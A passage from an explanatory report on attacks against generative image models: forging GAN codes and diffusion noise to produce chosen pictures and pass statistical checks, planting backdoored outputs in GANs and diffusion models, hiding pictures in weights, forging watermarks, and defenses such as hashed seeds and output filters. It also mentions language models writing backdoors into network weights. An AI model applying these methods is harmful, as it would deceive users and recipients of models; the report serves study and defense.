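They then tried class-conditional generators, which take a label such as "frog" or "ship" as well as a code. They assumed that the site picks the label at random and the attacker cannot change it. On CIFAR-10 with codes of 512 numbers, the error rose to 0.0091, but the attacker could still match every target under every label.

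The attack failed on the generators trained on coloured digits, where the typical error was still 21% of the brightness range with the longest code. Pasquini and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the training pictures. They estimated each collection's variety by its entropy, and the error was lower for collections with higher entropy. Since the three sets of generators had the same design, this is better evidence that variety matters than comparisons between different GANs. But there were only three collections, and they also differ in other ways, such as how much texture the pictures have.

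A family of GANs with a ResNet design, in which layers add corrections to their input, also resisted the attack, even when trained on CIFAR-10. Pasquini and colleagues suspect that the architecture is responsible, but they report no figures. It is also unclear whether these generators lack suitable codes or the search failed to find them.

A user who chooses the code can therefore make some generators output many unrelated pictures, but not every generator, and not every picture exactly.

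### Whether the forged codes look genuine

Pasquini and colleagues call their codes "statistically indistinguishable" from genuine ones. In every setting, 99% or 100% of them passed the Anderson–Darling test, which compares a code's numbers with the distribution that genuine codes are drawn from and gives extra weight to extreme values. Two other standard tests led to the same decisions. The codes for the coloured-digit generators passed too, even though the pictures were poor, so the pass rate measures only how ordinary the codes look.

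The pass rate is suspiciously high. Pasquini and colleagues set the test to reject 5% of genuine codes, so 128 genuine codes would all pass only about once in 700 tries. The penalty seems to make forged codes more regular than genuine ones. A site could notice this if one user submitted many codes, but not from a single code. The attacker could weaken the penalty to avoid being detected this way.

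The codes showed other signs of forgery. Their second moment was slightly higher than a normal distribution's, and their fourth slightly lower. When Pasquini and colleagues plotted the codes of one generator in two dimensions, those for handwritten characters clustered together.

A more basic problem is that none of the three tests depends on the order of the numbers. Suppose a site draws a genuine code of 512 numbers and someone sorts them from smallest to largest. The sorted code gets the same test results as the original, although a random draw would essentially never come out sorted.

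For a GAN, however, it is hard to say which arrangements are suspicious. The 512 numbers have no natural order, and a standard normal distribution gives the same probability density to every code with the same sum of squares. So a forged code with the right sum is no less probable than a typical genuine one. It is unusual because of the picture it produces, and the most direct way to see this is to run the generator.

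### Checking the noise of a diffusion model

The arrangement of the input values is easier to test in diffusion models, because their starting noise is a grid. Neighbouring values are independent in randomly drawn noise, but noise recovered from a picture often keeps traces of the picture's shapes.

Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, measured these traces in several models by averaging the twenty strongest correlations between values within 8 × 8 patches. For SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, the average was 0.036 for genuine noise and 0.155 for noise recovered by standard inversion. For DeepFloyd IF, the averages were 0.039 and 0.498. But for a diffusion model of faces, they were 0.039 and 0.045, a difference smaller than the variation in the measurements.

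*Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) describes a simpler measure, the average squared difference between neighbouring values in a small window. For independent standard normal values, this average should be about 2. A much lower average means the noise is too smooth.

An attacker can also learn to pass such tests. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, point out that penalties based on moments do not depend on the order of the noise values. They gave the image generator FLUX noise whose values had the correct spread but contained a pattern, and the resulting picture of a car was visibly degraded. They therefore added a penalty based on the power spectrum, which measures how strongly the noise contains waves of each frequency. In independent noise, no frequency should dominate. They wanted to help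 people find noise that gives more attractive pictures, but an attacker could add the same penalty to a search for noise that gives an offensive picture.

An even easier way to make recovered noise look genuine is to add random noise at the start of the inversion. Staniszewski and colleagues traced most of the correlation to the first tenth of the inversion steps, especially in smooth areas such as sky. Replacing the first steps with ordinary random noise removed much of the correlation without making the reconstructions worse. *SSI-DM* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise adds a little random noise to the picture and starts the inversion from there. The recovered noise looks properly random and still reproduces the picture closely.

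Min and colleagues also found that different random additions lead to nearly unrelated starting noises for almost the same picture. A site that blocks one known bad starting noise would therefore miss many others. Their main tests used pictures from standard collections of bedrooms and everyday objects, so the method may work less well for pictures far outside a model's training data. Even so, a site should not rely on tests of the noise alone.

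### Limiting what users can submit

A site can avoid most of these problems by choosing the code at random on its own server. Users who want to recreate a picture can save its seed, an integer from which a program computes the random numbers. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) found that several popular image tools use at most 2³² seeds, or about 4.3 billion, when they generate the noise on a CPU. Choosing among these seeds gives a user at most 32 bits of control over the noise. A freely chosen code of 512 numbers gives up to 16,384 bits, so it can specify a particular picture much more closely.

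If a site accepts longer seeds, it can pass each one through a cryptographic hash before drawing the noise. A hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. *NoisePrints* (Goren, Katzir and colleagues, 2025) uses one so that nobody can work backwards from a desired starting noise to a seed that produces it. Users can still try many seeds and keep the picture they like best, but they cannot use gradient search to find a seed.

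Sites that offer more control should still keep the generator's inner code spaces private. StyleGAN reproduces a given picture much less closely from sampled codes than from W+ codes or noise inputs, so a site that accepts only sampled codes gives users much less ability to output a picture of their choice. An age slider, for example, can move a code drawn by the server along one fixed direction without letting the user set all the numbers in the code.

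None of this helps if the generator runs in the visitor's browser and the site accepts the finished picture. An attacker could then upload any picture without using the generator. A photo-editing service has a similar problem, since its purpose is to find codes for pictures that users supply. It should check those pictures as carefully as any other uploads.

Some services accept raw numbers from users, though the best-documented examples are language models. These models normally convert a prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its words, but some services let users send the embeddings directly. NVIDIA offers this in its model-serving software and lists privacy among the benefits, because users can convert sensitive prompts before sending them. But a filter designed to read the words of a prompt can't check a prompt sent this way.

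The open-source server vLLM also has this option, but vLLM's *Prompt Embeds* warns, "Only enable this flag for trusted users!" because embeddings of the wrong shape can crash the server. A more serious flaw appeared in 2025. Some versions loaded users' embeddings without sufficient checks, so an attacker could crash the server and possibly run their own code on it, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. That attack does not depend on what the model can generate, so a service that accepts lists of numbers needs ordinary software security as well as checks on its outputs.

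### Inspecting the output

Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that their attack assumes a site that checks only the code, and that a stronger defender would check the picture. Checking the picture works even when the forged code looks ordinary, and it is easiest when the generator has a narrow purpose. A site that makes faces can reject any output in which a face detector finds no face, which would stop most cars, cartoons and pages of text. It would also need a filter for offensive pictures that contain faces.

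Filters make mistakes, and an attacker can search for them. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) shows that adjusting only a diffusion model's starting noise can make its output fool a detector of AI-generated pictures. Keeping the filter's weights private and limiting the number of attempts should make these mistakes harder to find.

### What the attacker gains

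An attacker who runs this search already has the target picture and could post it elsewhere, so the harm from a chosen code comes mostly from where the picture appears and who seems to have made it. A text-to-image service is different because a user can describe a picture that does not yet exist and receive it.

People may blame the site's owner. A pornographic picture on a company's own website is more convincing than a doctored screenshot, and other visitors may see it before anyone removes it. If the owner records which codes came from users, the company can at least show later that a user supplied the code for that picture.

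The attacker may also be able to get a banned picture past a filter. Some sites may scan uploaded pictures but not those their own generator produces. The attacker could then submit the picture as a code, which is a short list of numbers, and the generator would turn it back into the picture.

A user could also make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. Suppose a service adds a watermark to everything it generates so that people can recognise AI-made pictures. Someone could find a code that makes the service reproduce a genuine news photograph, then use the watermarked copy to argue that the event never happened.

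Attackers can sometimes forge a watermark without submitting anything to the service. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an attack that copies the watermark from a picture the provider's model generated. Because that model is secret, the attacker uses a substitute to estimate the starting noise behind the watermarked picture. The attacker then slightly alters another picture, real or generated, until it passes the provider's watermark check. The changes can be noticeable in small pictures, especially in text and faces. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, also describes an attack that transfers a watermark to a new picture. This works because the watermark depends on the starting noise, not on what the picture shows.

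*Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) proposes a way to prevent false claims of authorship. The person generating a picture computes the starting noise from a hash of their identity, the prompt, the model settings and some random bits, none of which need to be secret. In a dispute, an adjudicator regenerates the picture from this information and estimates how often random noise would give an equally close match. The claim succeeds only if this probability is below a tiny threshold, such as 2⁻⁵⁰.

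A forger who inverts someone else's photograph might find a starting noise that reproduces it, but they would also need information under their own name that hashes to such a noise. Lee and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about the hash, a forger can do essentially no better than guessing. At the 2⁻⁵⁰ threshold, a million guesses would succeed with probability less than one in a billion.

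In tests with two versions of Stable Diffusion, the method accepted almost every genuine claim, even after heavy compression or small rotations. But the 2⁻⁵⁰ figure is an extrapolation, because Lee and colleagues could directly check their estimates only down to about 2⁻¹⁷.

A service could use the same method to defend itself, by promising to generate pictures only from noise produced by hashing. An accuser would then have to produce the information that was hashed, since a matching starting noise alone would prove nothing. But like a public log of outputs, this defense depends on the service's honesty and does not cover other people's use of public weights.

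## Can a supplier plant a picture in a GAN before releasing it?

A service can stop users from choosing its pictures by drawing every code itself. This works only if ordinary codes give normal pictures, and a supplier can alter a generator so that some don't. Rawat and colleagues altered a copy of StyleGAN to produce a stop sign for one code, which they had drawn at random in the usual way. The altered copy still produced faces for practically every other code.

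Security researchers call a hidden behaviour like this a backdoor. The input that sets it off is the trigger, and the output it produces is the target.

### Fidelity and stealth

Rawat and colleagues consider a supplier who either trains a generator from scratch or tampers with a good one, then uploads the result to a public model collection. The victim downloads it and runs it without retraining. After that, the supplier may control all or part of the code, know the random seed, or know only that the victim is using the generator.

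The supplier has two goals. Fidelity means that trigger codes produce the target pictures. Stealth means that codes from the normal sampling distribution still produce normal pictures. The supplier trains the altered generator to reduce a loss with one term for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}$$

In the simplest case there is one trigger code z_t and one target picture x_t, and the supplier already has a clean generator G to imitate. The loss for the altered generator G* is then

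$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_{\text{sample}}}\lVert G^*(z) - G(z)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert G^*(z_t) - x_t\rVert_2^2$$

The first term measures how much the pictures for ordinary codes have changed, and the second measures how far the output for the trigger is from the target. Raising λ brings the planted picture closer to the target but disturbs the normal pictures more. In tests on small generators, any λ between 1 and 100 gave an effective attack. Rawat and colleagues think this is because the generators had more weights than they needed, over 2.3 million for pictures of at most 32 × 32 pixels.

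A planted picture can't be perfectly hidden if its trigger lies among ordinary codes. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so codes very close to the trigger must also produce something like the stop sign. But the affected region can be tiny. Rawat and colleagues found that the output changed abruptly near the trigger, and a random code of 512 numbers almost never lands close to any particular point.

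### Ways of planting a picture

The obvious method is to add copies of the target picture to the training data. Rawat and colleagues found that the target had to make up at least a tenth of the data before the generator reproduced it reasonably well, and training then became unstable. A generator that learns such data faithfully will produce the target about a tenth of the time in ordinary use.

Another simple method is to attach a second generator and a rule that switches to it when the input is the trigger. This achieves both goals perfectly, but anyone who examines the architecture can see the extra branch. The method would suit a supplier who keeps the model on their own server and sells access to it.

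Salem, Sautter and colleagues published the first backdoor attack on GANs in *BAAAN* (2020). They trained one generator against two discriminators. One discriminator compared the pictures generated from ordinary codes with the normal training data, and the other compared the pictures generated from trigger codes with the target data. To make a trigger code, they drew an ordinary code and changed its last number to −100, which a standard normal distribution essentially never produces. When the target was a single picture, the generator reproduced it with almost no error.

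This method requires control over the whole training process, and a generator like StyleGAN is expensive to train. Rawat and colleagues proposed three alternatives, two of which start from an already trained generator.

| Method | What the supplier does | Needs the training data | Needs a finished generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAAN | Trains from scratch with a second discriminator | Yes | No |
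| TrAIL (training with adversarial loss) | Trains from scratch with the fidelity term added to the usual loss | Yes | No |
| ReD (retraining with distillation) | Retrains the weights of a finished generator | No | Yes |
| ReX (retraining with expansion) | Adds weights to a finished generator and trains only those | No | Yes |

ReD and ReX need no training data because the clean generator can produce as many normal pictures as the supplier wants. ReD trains the altered generator to imitate the clean one on ordinary codes and to produce the target when given the trigger. ReX keeps the original weights unchanged and adds new units beside the existing ones in some layers. It trains these units to contribute almost nothing for ordinary codes, but to turn the output into the target when given the trigger.

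Rawat and colleagues tested all four methods by planting their devil's face in generators of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The target error in the table is the squared distance between the target and the generator's output for the trigger. For the clean generators, which have no trigger, it is the smallest such distance found by a search over codes.

| Generator | Digits: FID | Digits: target error | CIFAR-10: FID | CIFAR-10: target error |
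|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.7 | 821 | 51.4 | 263 |
| BAAAN | 9.7 | 0.14 | 54.3 | 1.0 |
| TrAIL | 7.9 | 0.16 | 53.6 | 2.3 |
| ReD | 7.0 | 0.008 | 51.5 | 0.003 |
| ReX | 7.0 | 0.41 | 51.6 | 0.003 |

The search found nothing close to the devil in the clean generators, so here the supplier seems to have given the network a new ability. ReD and ReX did this with almost no effect on the quality of ordinary output. The attacks also worked on a different type of generator, a variational autoencoder with only 195,000 weights, so a network doesn't have to be large to hold a planted picture.

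The triggers in these tests were ordinary random draws. ReD and ReX also worked when the trigger was a code of 100 zeros, or one in which every number was 100. TrAIL was less flexible, and the digit generator's FID rose to 278 with the all-zero trigger. A supplier using ReD or ReX can therefore choose almost any trigger. If the trigger is an ordinary draw, testing codes for unusual numbers gives a site no reason to reject it. Unlike the attackers in the previous section, the supplier doesn't have to make a forged code look genuine.

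### The stop sign in StyleGAN

Planting a picture in StyleGAN was easier in one respect, because its synthesis network can already produce many pictures that are not faces. Rawat and colleagues first searched W+ for a code that reproduced a photograph of a stop sign, using the perceptual loss from the 2019 experiments with cats and cars. The code they found consists of 9,216 numbers, but an ordinary user supplies only 512.

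The released generator copies one vector w to all eighteen inputs of the synthesis network. Rawat and colleagues replaced this step with a trained layer that takes in 512 numbers and outputs 9,216. The layer learned to output eighteen copies of w for ordinary codes, as before, and the stop sign's W+ code for the trigger.

The new layer has 512 × 9,216 weights, or about 4.7 million, and makes the generator 18% larger. Rawat and colleagues consider this increase substantial, but not large enough to look suspicious immediately. Finding the code and training the layer took less than a day on one graphics processor, while training StyleGAN takes about 41 days on a processor of the same type.

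Across 10,000 random codes, the pixel values changed by just over 2% on average. Some change was likely, because a single layer of this kind cannot easily change its output for one input without affecting others. A 2% change would be hard to see if it were spread evenly, but some faces may have changed more.

The planted sign had visible flaws in its centre and at the bottom of the background. The W+ code had already produced the same flaws in the original synthesis network, and planting the picture did not make it worse. The original network could therefore already represent the sign, and the alteration only made it reachable from Z, the space from which codes are ordinarily sampled.

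This difference is crucial for a website that accepts only sampled codes. Its users would probably never find a stop sign in the released StyleGAN, but anyone who knows the trigger can produce one from the altered version with an ordinary code.

The alteration also changes where the information about the picture is stored. A W+ code found by searching can hold details of the picture, but the stop sign's trigger is drawn at random, so it can't hold any details of the sign. Those details are in the weights of the new layer. The altered file therefore contains the picture in a much stronger sense than the released StyleGAN does, even though both can output it.

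### Planting a second generator

A supplier may want to plant many pictures instead of one. Each code produces only one picture, so the supplier needs at least as many triggers as planted pictures. In one experiment, Rawat and colleagues used as triggers all codes whose first 50 numbers were zero and whose last 50 were ordinary random values. This gives an unlimited supply of triggers, and a normal draw won't hit one by accident because it has no realistic chance of containing even one exact zero.

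They first made all of these codes produce the devil's face. This worked, but less precisely than with a single trigger. The average target error was 7.8 with ReD and 22.7 with ReX.

Then they made each trigger produce a different picture of clothing, so that a generator of handwritten digits also contained a hidden generator of shirts and shoes. The separate clothing generator they trained to supply the examples had an FID of 0.41, compared with 0.97 for the clothes hidden by ReD and 3.67 for those hidden by ReX. But ReD changed the ordinary digits about twenty times as much as ReX did, measured by squared distance. A supplier may therefore have to choose between higher-quality hidden pictures and better stealth.

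Salem and colleagues similarly hid handwritten digits in a generator of CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits' FID was 4.6, about 3% worse than that of a GAN built to produce digits, and the photographs' FID was within 2% of a clean generator's.

In their main experiments, the hidden pictures came from part of the generator's normal range. For example, a generator of celebrity faces produced only women when triggered. No single picture would look wrong, but a dataset of them would be badly skewed. Rawat and colleagues give a related example in which a generator of anonymised data also produces data about real people.

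Planted pictures that somewhat resemble the generator's normal ones do not have to be rare, because the proof that triggers must have probability zero applies only when the two are entirely unlike. A supplier who wants to skew a dataset slightly could let the extra pictures appear in ordinary sampling.

### Hiding a task in the training data

All these attacks require control over the generator or its training. In *Neeko*, Chu, Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who only contributes pictures to the training data, for example as a partner in a joint project. They call the attack model hijacking because it gives somebody else's GAN a second task.

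Neeko hides a small picture inside a large one. The simplest way to shrink a picture from 256 × 256 pixels to 32 × 32 is to keep one pixel out of every 64. An attacker who knows which pixels will be kept can change mostly those. The large picture then looks almost the same, but shrinking it produces a different picture. A GAN trained on enough of these learns to generate new ones, such as a face that shrinks to a handwritten digit.

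Chu and colleagues trained StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, on 120,000 celebrity faces, 30% of which contained hidden pictures. When the hidden pictures were digits, the FID of the ordinary faces was 4.99, only 1.36 higher than for a GAN trained on clean faces. About 30% of the generated pictures also contained a hidden picture.

Other combinations worked less well. In a test with StyleGAN2, the hidden pictures had an FID of 6 when they were digits and 43 when they were cartoon faces. When cartoon faces were hidden in chest X-rays, their FID was about 70 and the full-size X-rays also became noticeably worse. Combining church photographs with celebrity faces gave unsatisfactory results. The hidden pictures must also be small, about an eighth of the width and height of the normal ones.

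Preparing the training data is the slow part. The standard method for hiding pictures took about 83 hours for 36,000 of them. Chu and colleagues trained a network that did it in under two hours, after up to five hours of training. With either method, mirroring the large picture or shifting it slightly destroys the hidden one. To prevent this, Chu and colleagues trained a small decoder to extract the hidden picture, instead of shrinking the large picture in the ordinary way. The decoder worked on mirrored and shifted pictures, but it somewhat reduced the quality of the faces.

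Neeko needs no trigger code. An attacker can draw ordinary codes, shrink the resulting pictures and keep the ones they want. They can also train a classifier to recognise codes that lead to hidden pictures, then move other codes towards those. Because the hidden pictures are visible only after shrinking, they can appear often without anyone noticing.

One possible motive is what Chu and colleagues call parasitic computing, in which the attacker gets a free generator at the victim's expense. They estimate that training StyleGAN3 costs about $2,400 and hosting a GAN costs $1.38 an hour. These savings seem too small to justify getting tens of thousands of altered pictures into someone else's training data, especially if the resulting generator makes only tiny pictures. An attacker who wants to embarrass the owner has a better reason, because they could show that a company's face generator also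 makes pornographic pictures, and the company would have to explain where those came from.

### Who is harmed if the trigger almost never comes up

If ordinary sampling never produces the trigger, ordinary users never see the planted picture. An attacker who can submit codes or an employee with access to the system can still produce it. If neither does, any harm would have to be indirect.

The codes may be predictable, because a fixed seed always gives the same ones. Suppose a supplier releases a generator with a sample program that always uses seed 5, and a company uses this program to make 10,000 faces. The supplier can run the program in advance and choose the 7,000th code as the trigger. The stop sign will then appear in the company's dataset, even though a fresh random draw would never produce it.

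Rawat and colleagues point out that a supplier can encourage this by publishing sample code with a fixed seed. NVIDIA's own sample code for StyleGAN uses one, so it wouldn't look suspicious. A similar trick could work on sites that let people type in a seed, since some numbers, such as 42, are far more popular than others. But the attack is easy to disrupt, since it would fail with a different seed or a software version that draws the numbers in a different order.

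Rawat and colleagues also worry about companies that train other models on generated pictures. If such a company discovered a backdoor in the generator, it might have to prove that no planted picture had entered its training data. If it couldn't, it might have to scrap every product built on that data and notify its customers.

This would be expensive, mostly because of uncertainty rather than the planted picture itself. If the trigger never came up, there would be no contamination. Even if it came up once, one stop sign among 100,000 faces would probably have little effect on a model trained on them.

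Tampering that affects ordinary outputs is a more serious threat to training data. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models to add a faint pattern to their pictures of one class, such as airplanes. The pictures still showed airplanes and had the correct labels. The researchers then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated pictures, and the classifiers learned to associate the pattern with airplanes. An attacker could add the pattern to a picture of something else to make a classifier call it an airplane.

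On CIFAR-10, this succeeded for between 63% and nearly 100% of pictures, depending on the pattern. The classifiers were slightly more accurate on normal pictures than those trained without generated data, so the victim would have no obvious reason to investigate. With a retrained Stable Diffusion and larger pictures, the success rate was lower, at 47% to 64%. Lu and colleagues did not test GANs, but a GAN that reproduced the pattern reliably should have the same effect. This attack doesn't depend on a rare code, as the stop sign example did, because the victim triggers it by using the generator normally.

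The remaining harm is to the victim's reputation. Rawat and colleagues argue that the possibility of an offensive output could be enough to cause harm, because a chief compliance officer who learned of it would shut the generator down immediately. If so, an attacker could cause damage just by revealing the trigger.

But if the existence of an offensive output were enough reason to stop using a generator, companies would also have to stop using the original StyleGAN, since anyone with its weights can search W+ for an offensive picture. A planted picture is worse because somebody put it there deliberately and it can be reached through the generator's normal input. It also gives the company good reason to distrust the rest of the file. These are reasons to replace the generator, but they don't mean that any customer has seen the picture.

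### Has anyone done it?

No supplier appears to have been publicly caught planting a picture in a GAN to harm users. The known examples come from researchers. Rawat and colleagues have released models and notebooks that demonstrate their attacks on StyleGAN and on WaveGAN, which generates sounds. IBM Research's *AI diffusion models can be tricked into generating manipulated images* describes planted outputs such as a cat and a high-top sneaker, and presents the serious harms only as possibilities.

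Real attacks through shared model files have so far used ordinary malicious software. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites the nullifAI incident on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. It involved a file format that can run code when someone loads the model. A newer format, SafeTensors, prevents this, but it doesn't stop a generator's weights from producing a planted picture.

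For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, all of them language models, with 2,428 downloads in total. Some had a program attached after the weights for taking control of a Windows computer, and others had hidden instructions in the template that formats users' messages. None of the attacks Düzgün describes depended on altered weights.

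This is some evidence that attackers prefer other methods, which makes sense because control of a victim's computer is usually more useful to them than an embarrassing picture. It is only weak evidence that nobody has planted pictures, because the scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden data, not for unusual behaviour in the weights. A well-planted picture might also go unnoticed for years.

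Developers can also use this mechanism legitimately, as a watermark. They train a generator to give a secret response to a secret input, then use that response to prove ownership if someone steals the model. Hu and Pang note in *Ownership Infringement Detection for Generative Adversarial Networks against Model Stealing* that earlier methods of proving ownership of a GAN required tampering with its training data or training process. A hidden behaviour therefore doesn't prove bad intent, though a recipient would have trouble telling a watermark from an attack.

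Researchers still take the threat seriously. *GhostSplat* (2026) studies it in networks that build 3D scenes from a few photographs. The attacker retrains a public model and republishes it as an improved "v2", which victims then use without retraining.

Attacks like this are also becoming easier. In 2021, planting a picture in StyleGAN required understanding its architecture in detail. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) gave general-purpose language models a network's weights and a plain-language description of the backdoor to add. The language models edited the weights directly and produced working backdoors in several types of network, while largely preserving normal performance. If the same approach works on image generators, a supplier may no longer need much expertise to plant a picture.

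## Can pictures be planted in diffusion models too?

Rawat and colleagues needed less than a day to make StyleGAN produce a stop sign from one particular 512-number code. Diffusion models differ from GANs in several ways that affect whether the same could be done to them.

A diffusion model's starting noise is as large as the picture or its compressed version, so the trigger can be a pattern added to any random noise instead of one particular code. The network also runs many times for each picture, and the output depends on every step as well as on the starting noise (*Diff-Cleanse*, 2024), so a planted picture has to survive all of the steps.

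Many diffusion models also take a text prompt. In Stable Diffusion and similar models, an encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which the denoising network uses to guide the picture (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Responsible Diffusion*). A word or phrase can therefore be a trigger too.

Jiang and Haghtalab proved that some diffusion models can produce any picture, given the right starting noise. Planting a picture in such a model ties something it could already draw to an input that someone can easily supply, such as a simple pattern, a short key or a phrase.

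### Patterns in the starting noise

The first attacks added a trigger pattern to the starting noise. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, retrained a public generator of celebrity faces to draw one particular cat whenever the noise contained a pair of glasses. For some training examples, their attack, BadDiffusion, gradually turns the cat into noise containing the glasses, and the network learns to reverse this. Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, blended a picture such as Hello Kitty into the noise, or stuck a small white square onto it. The trigger could produce one specific picture, with an average squared error of around 0.0001, or varied pictures of a chosen class. But TrojDiff assumes that the attacker also designs the sampler, the procedure that carries out the denoising steps. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, extended the attack to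 more types of diffusion models and to many standard samplers, including some that BadDiffusion fails on.

These attacks require control over training. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier by adding a trigger to some training pictures and changing their labels. A diffusion model's training data contains pictures but no starting noise, so doctored pictures alone cannot train the network to respond to a pattern in the noise. The attacker must also change how training adds noise. A supplier can do this by retraining a public model and releasing the result. BadDiffusion needed to poison only 5% of the training examples for most triggers and targets on CIFAR-10, and 20% for the larger celebrity faces.

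Both papers by Chou and his co-authors assume that a careful user measures FID before accepting a downloaded model. That check would not catch BadDiffusion, because the altered CIFAR-10 models often had a better FID than the original. The extra training may have improved their ordinary pictures.

### One seed and one step

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hiding Images in Diffusion Models by Editing Learned Score Functions*, found a way to avoid the long chain of steps. They tie a secret picture to a key made of a random seed and a step number, by default step 500 of 1,000. The seed determines a grid of noise, z_s. To recover the picture, the recipient runs the network once on this noise, with the step number set to t_s, and computes

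$$f_\theta(z_s, t_s) = \frac{z_s - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t_s}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_s, t_s)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t_s}}}$$

Here ε_θ is the noise that the network predicts, and ᾱ again falls from 1 to nearly 0 as noise replaces the picture. Diffusion models normally use this formula to estimate the clean picture from a partly noised one, by subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling the rest. But z_s is pure noise, so the secret picture has to come from the network's prediction.

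To plant the picture x_s, Chen and colleagues adjust the weights of a finished model to reduce

$$\lVert f_\theta(z_s, t_s) - x_s \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon_{\text{original}}(x_t, t)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term measures how accurately the key recovers the picture. The second measures how much the network's predictions have changed for ordinary noised pictures x_t at random steps. They correspond to the fidelity and stealth terms in the attacks on GANs. Chen and colleagues say that the method does not need the original training data, although the second term still needs ordinary pictures.

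They also limit how many weights change. They measure which weights affect the loss most, then adjust only the layers with the most of these weights (15 layers in the small model and 45 in the larger one). Adjusting every weight in the small model recovered the secret slightly better (53.6 decibels instead of 52.9) but changed the ordinary pictures much more.

The tests used two generators, one for 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 pictures and one for 256 × 256 pictures of bedrooms. The secrets were natural photographs, which are harder to store than the simple icons in most earlier work. In the table, "ordinary pictures" shows how closely the altered model's output matches the original's when both start from the same noise.

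| Picture size and method | Secret picture (PSNR, dB) | FID | Ordinary pictures (PSNR, dB) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, original model | – | 4.79 | – | – |
| 32 × 32, BadDiffusion | 22.1 | 6.88 | 23.8 | 4.87 |
| 32 × 32, TrojDiff | 46.5 | 4.64 | 28.7 | 12.72 |
| 32 × 32, Chen and colleagues (2025) | 52.9 | 4.77 | 31.1 | 0.04 |
| 256 × 256, original model | – | 7.46 | – | – |
| 256 × 256, BadDiffusion | 17.7 | 15.75 | 16.4 | 31.92 |
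| 256 × 256, TrojDiff | 24.7 | 14.36 | 18.7 | 83.68 |
| 256 × 256, Chen and colleagues (2025) | 39.3 | 8.39 | 23.3 | 0.18 |

At 52.9 decibels, the typical error is about 0.2% of the brightness range, less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. At 39.3 decibels it is about 1%, which is still hard to see. Planting a picture took about two and a half minutes for the small model and eleven for the larger one on a gaming graphics card. The older attacks took hours or days because they retrained the whole denoising process.

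A model can hold several hidden pictures, each with its own key. With four pictures in the small model, recovery fell only to 49.4 decibels, and the ordinary pictures changed no more than with one. The larger model also recovered all four well, at 38.3 decibels, but the match between its ordinary pictures and the original model's fell from 23.3 to 17.8 decibels. At 17.8 decibels, the typical difference is about 13% of the brightness range.

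The method worked about as well on three other types of diffusion model, and the choice of step made little difference. All these models generate pixels directly. Chen and colleagues did not test models like Stable Diffusion, which first generate a compressed picture. They also leave for future work the problem of making the secret survive pruning or compression of the weights.

### What an inspector would see

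Suppose an inspector examines the altered model without knowing the key. For the small model, the difference between FIDs of 4.77 and 4.79 is too small to mean anything. The larger model's FID is about 12% worse than the original's, but the inspector would need the original's score to notice, and even then, a slightly worse FID could have many innocent causes.

An inspector learns more by generating pictures from the same noise with both models. The pictures typically differ by about 3% of the brightness range for the small model and 7% for the larger one. The difference shows that someone has changed the weights, which the inspector could also learn by comparing the two files. It doesn't show that the change hides a picture, because people retrain public models for many ordinary reasons.

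An inspector who knew the method could try every key. If the seed has 32 bits, there are about 4.3 trillion combinations of seed and step, and each requires one run of the network. The search would take a lot of computation but might be feasible for a small model. With a longer seed, there would be too many combinations to try.

Chen and colleagues present their method as a way to communicate secretly, not as an attack. Their scenario comes from a classic problem in which two prisoners must exchange messages through a warden who reads everything. A sender hides a picture in a model and publishes the model, and the recipient extracts the picture with a key the two share privately. An inspector takes the warden's place and sees only a model that seems to work normally.

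The method suits this purpose better than an attack on a website. Ordinary generation starts from noise at step 1,000, and by step 500 the network's input already contains a faint picture, so the network practically never receives pure noise at that step. A visitor who typed the secret seed into an ordinary service should therefore still get an ordinary picture. Seeing the secret picture requires running the network directly, which anyone with the weights can do.

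A company that hosts the file could still distribute a stolen or illegal picture without knowing it. The key is only a few bytes long, so the details of the picture must be in the weights, as with the planted stop sign.

### Fewer poisoned examples

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) replaced visible trigger patterns with learned ones that are hard to see in the noise, and planted several trigger–target pairs in one model. But attacks still needed to poison many of the training examples, usually 5% to 20% according to *PureDiffusion* (2024).

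*TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) reduced this by choosing the trigger more carefully. Earlier attackers picked an arbitrary pattern, such as a stop sign, and trained the model to connect it with the target. Truong and Le first used an unaltered model to find a faint pattern that already pushed its output towards the target, so the later training had less to change. The table shows how often the trigger produced the target, a picture of a hat, in models trained on CIFAR-10. UIBDiffusion, a 2025 attack, also uses nearly invisible triggers.

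| Share of training data poisoned | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
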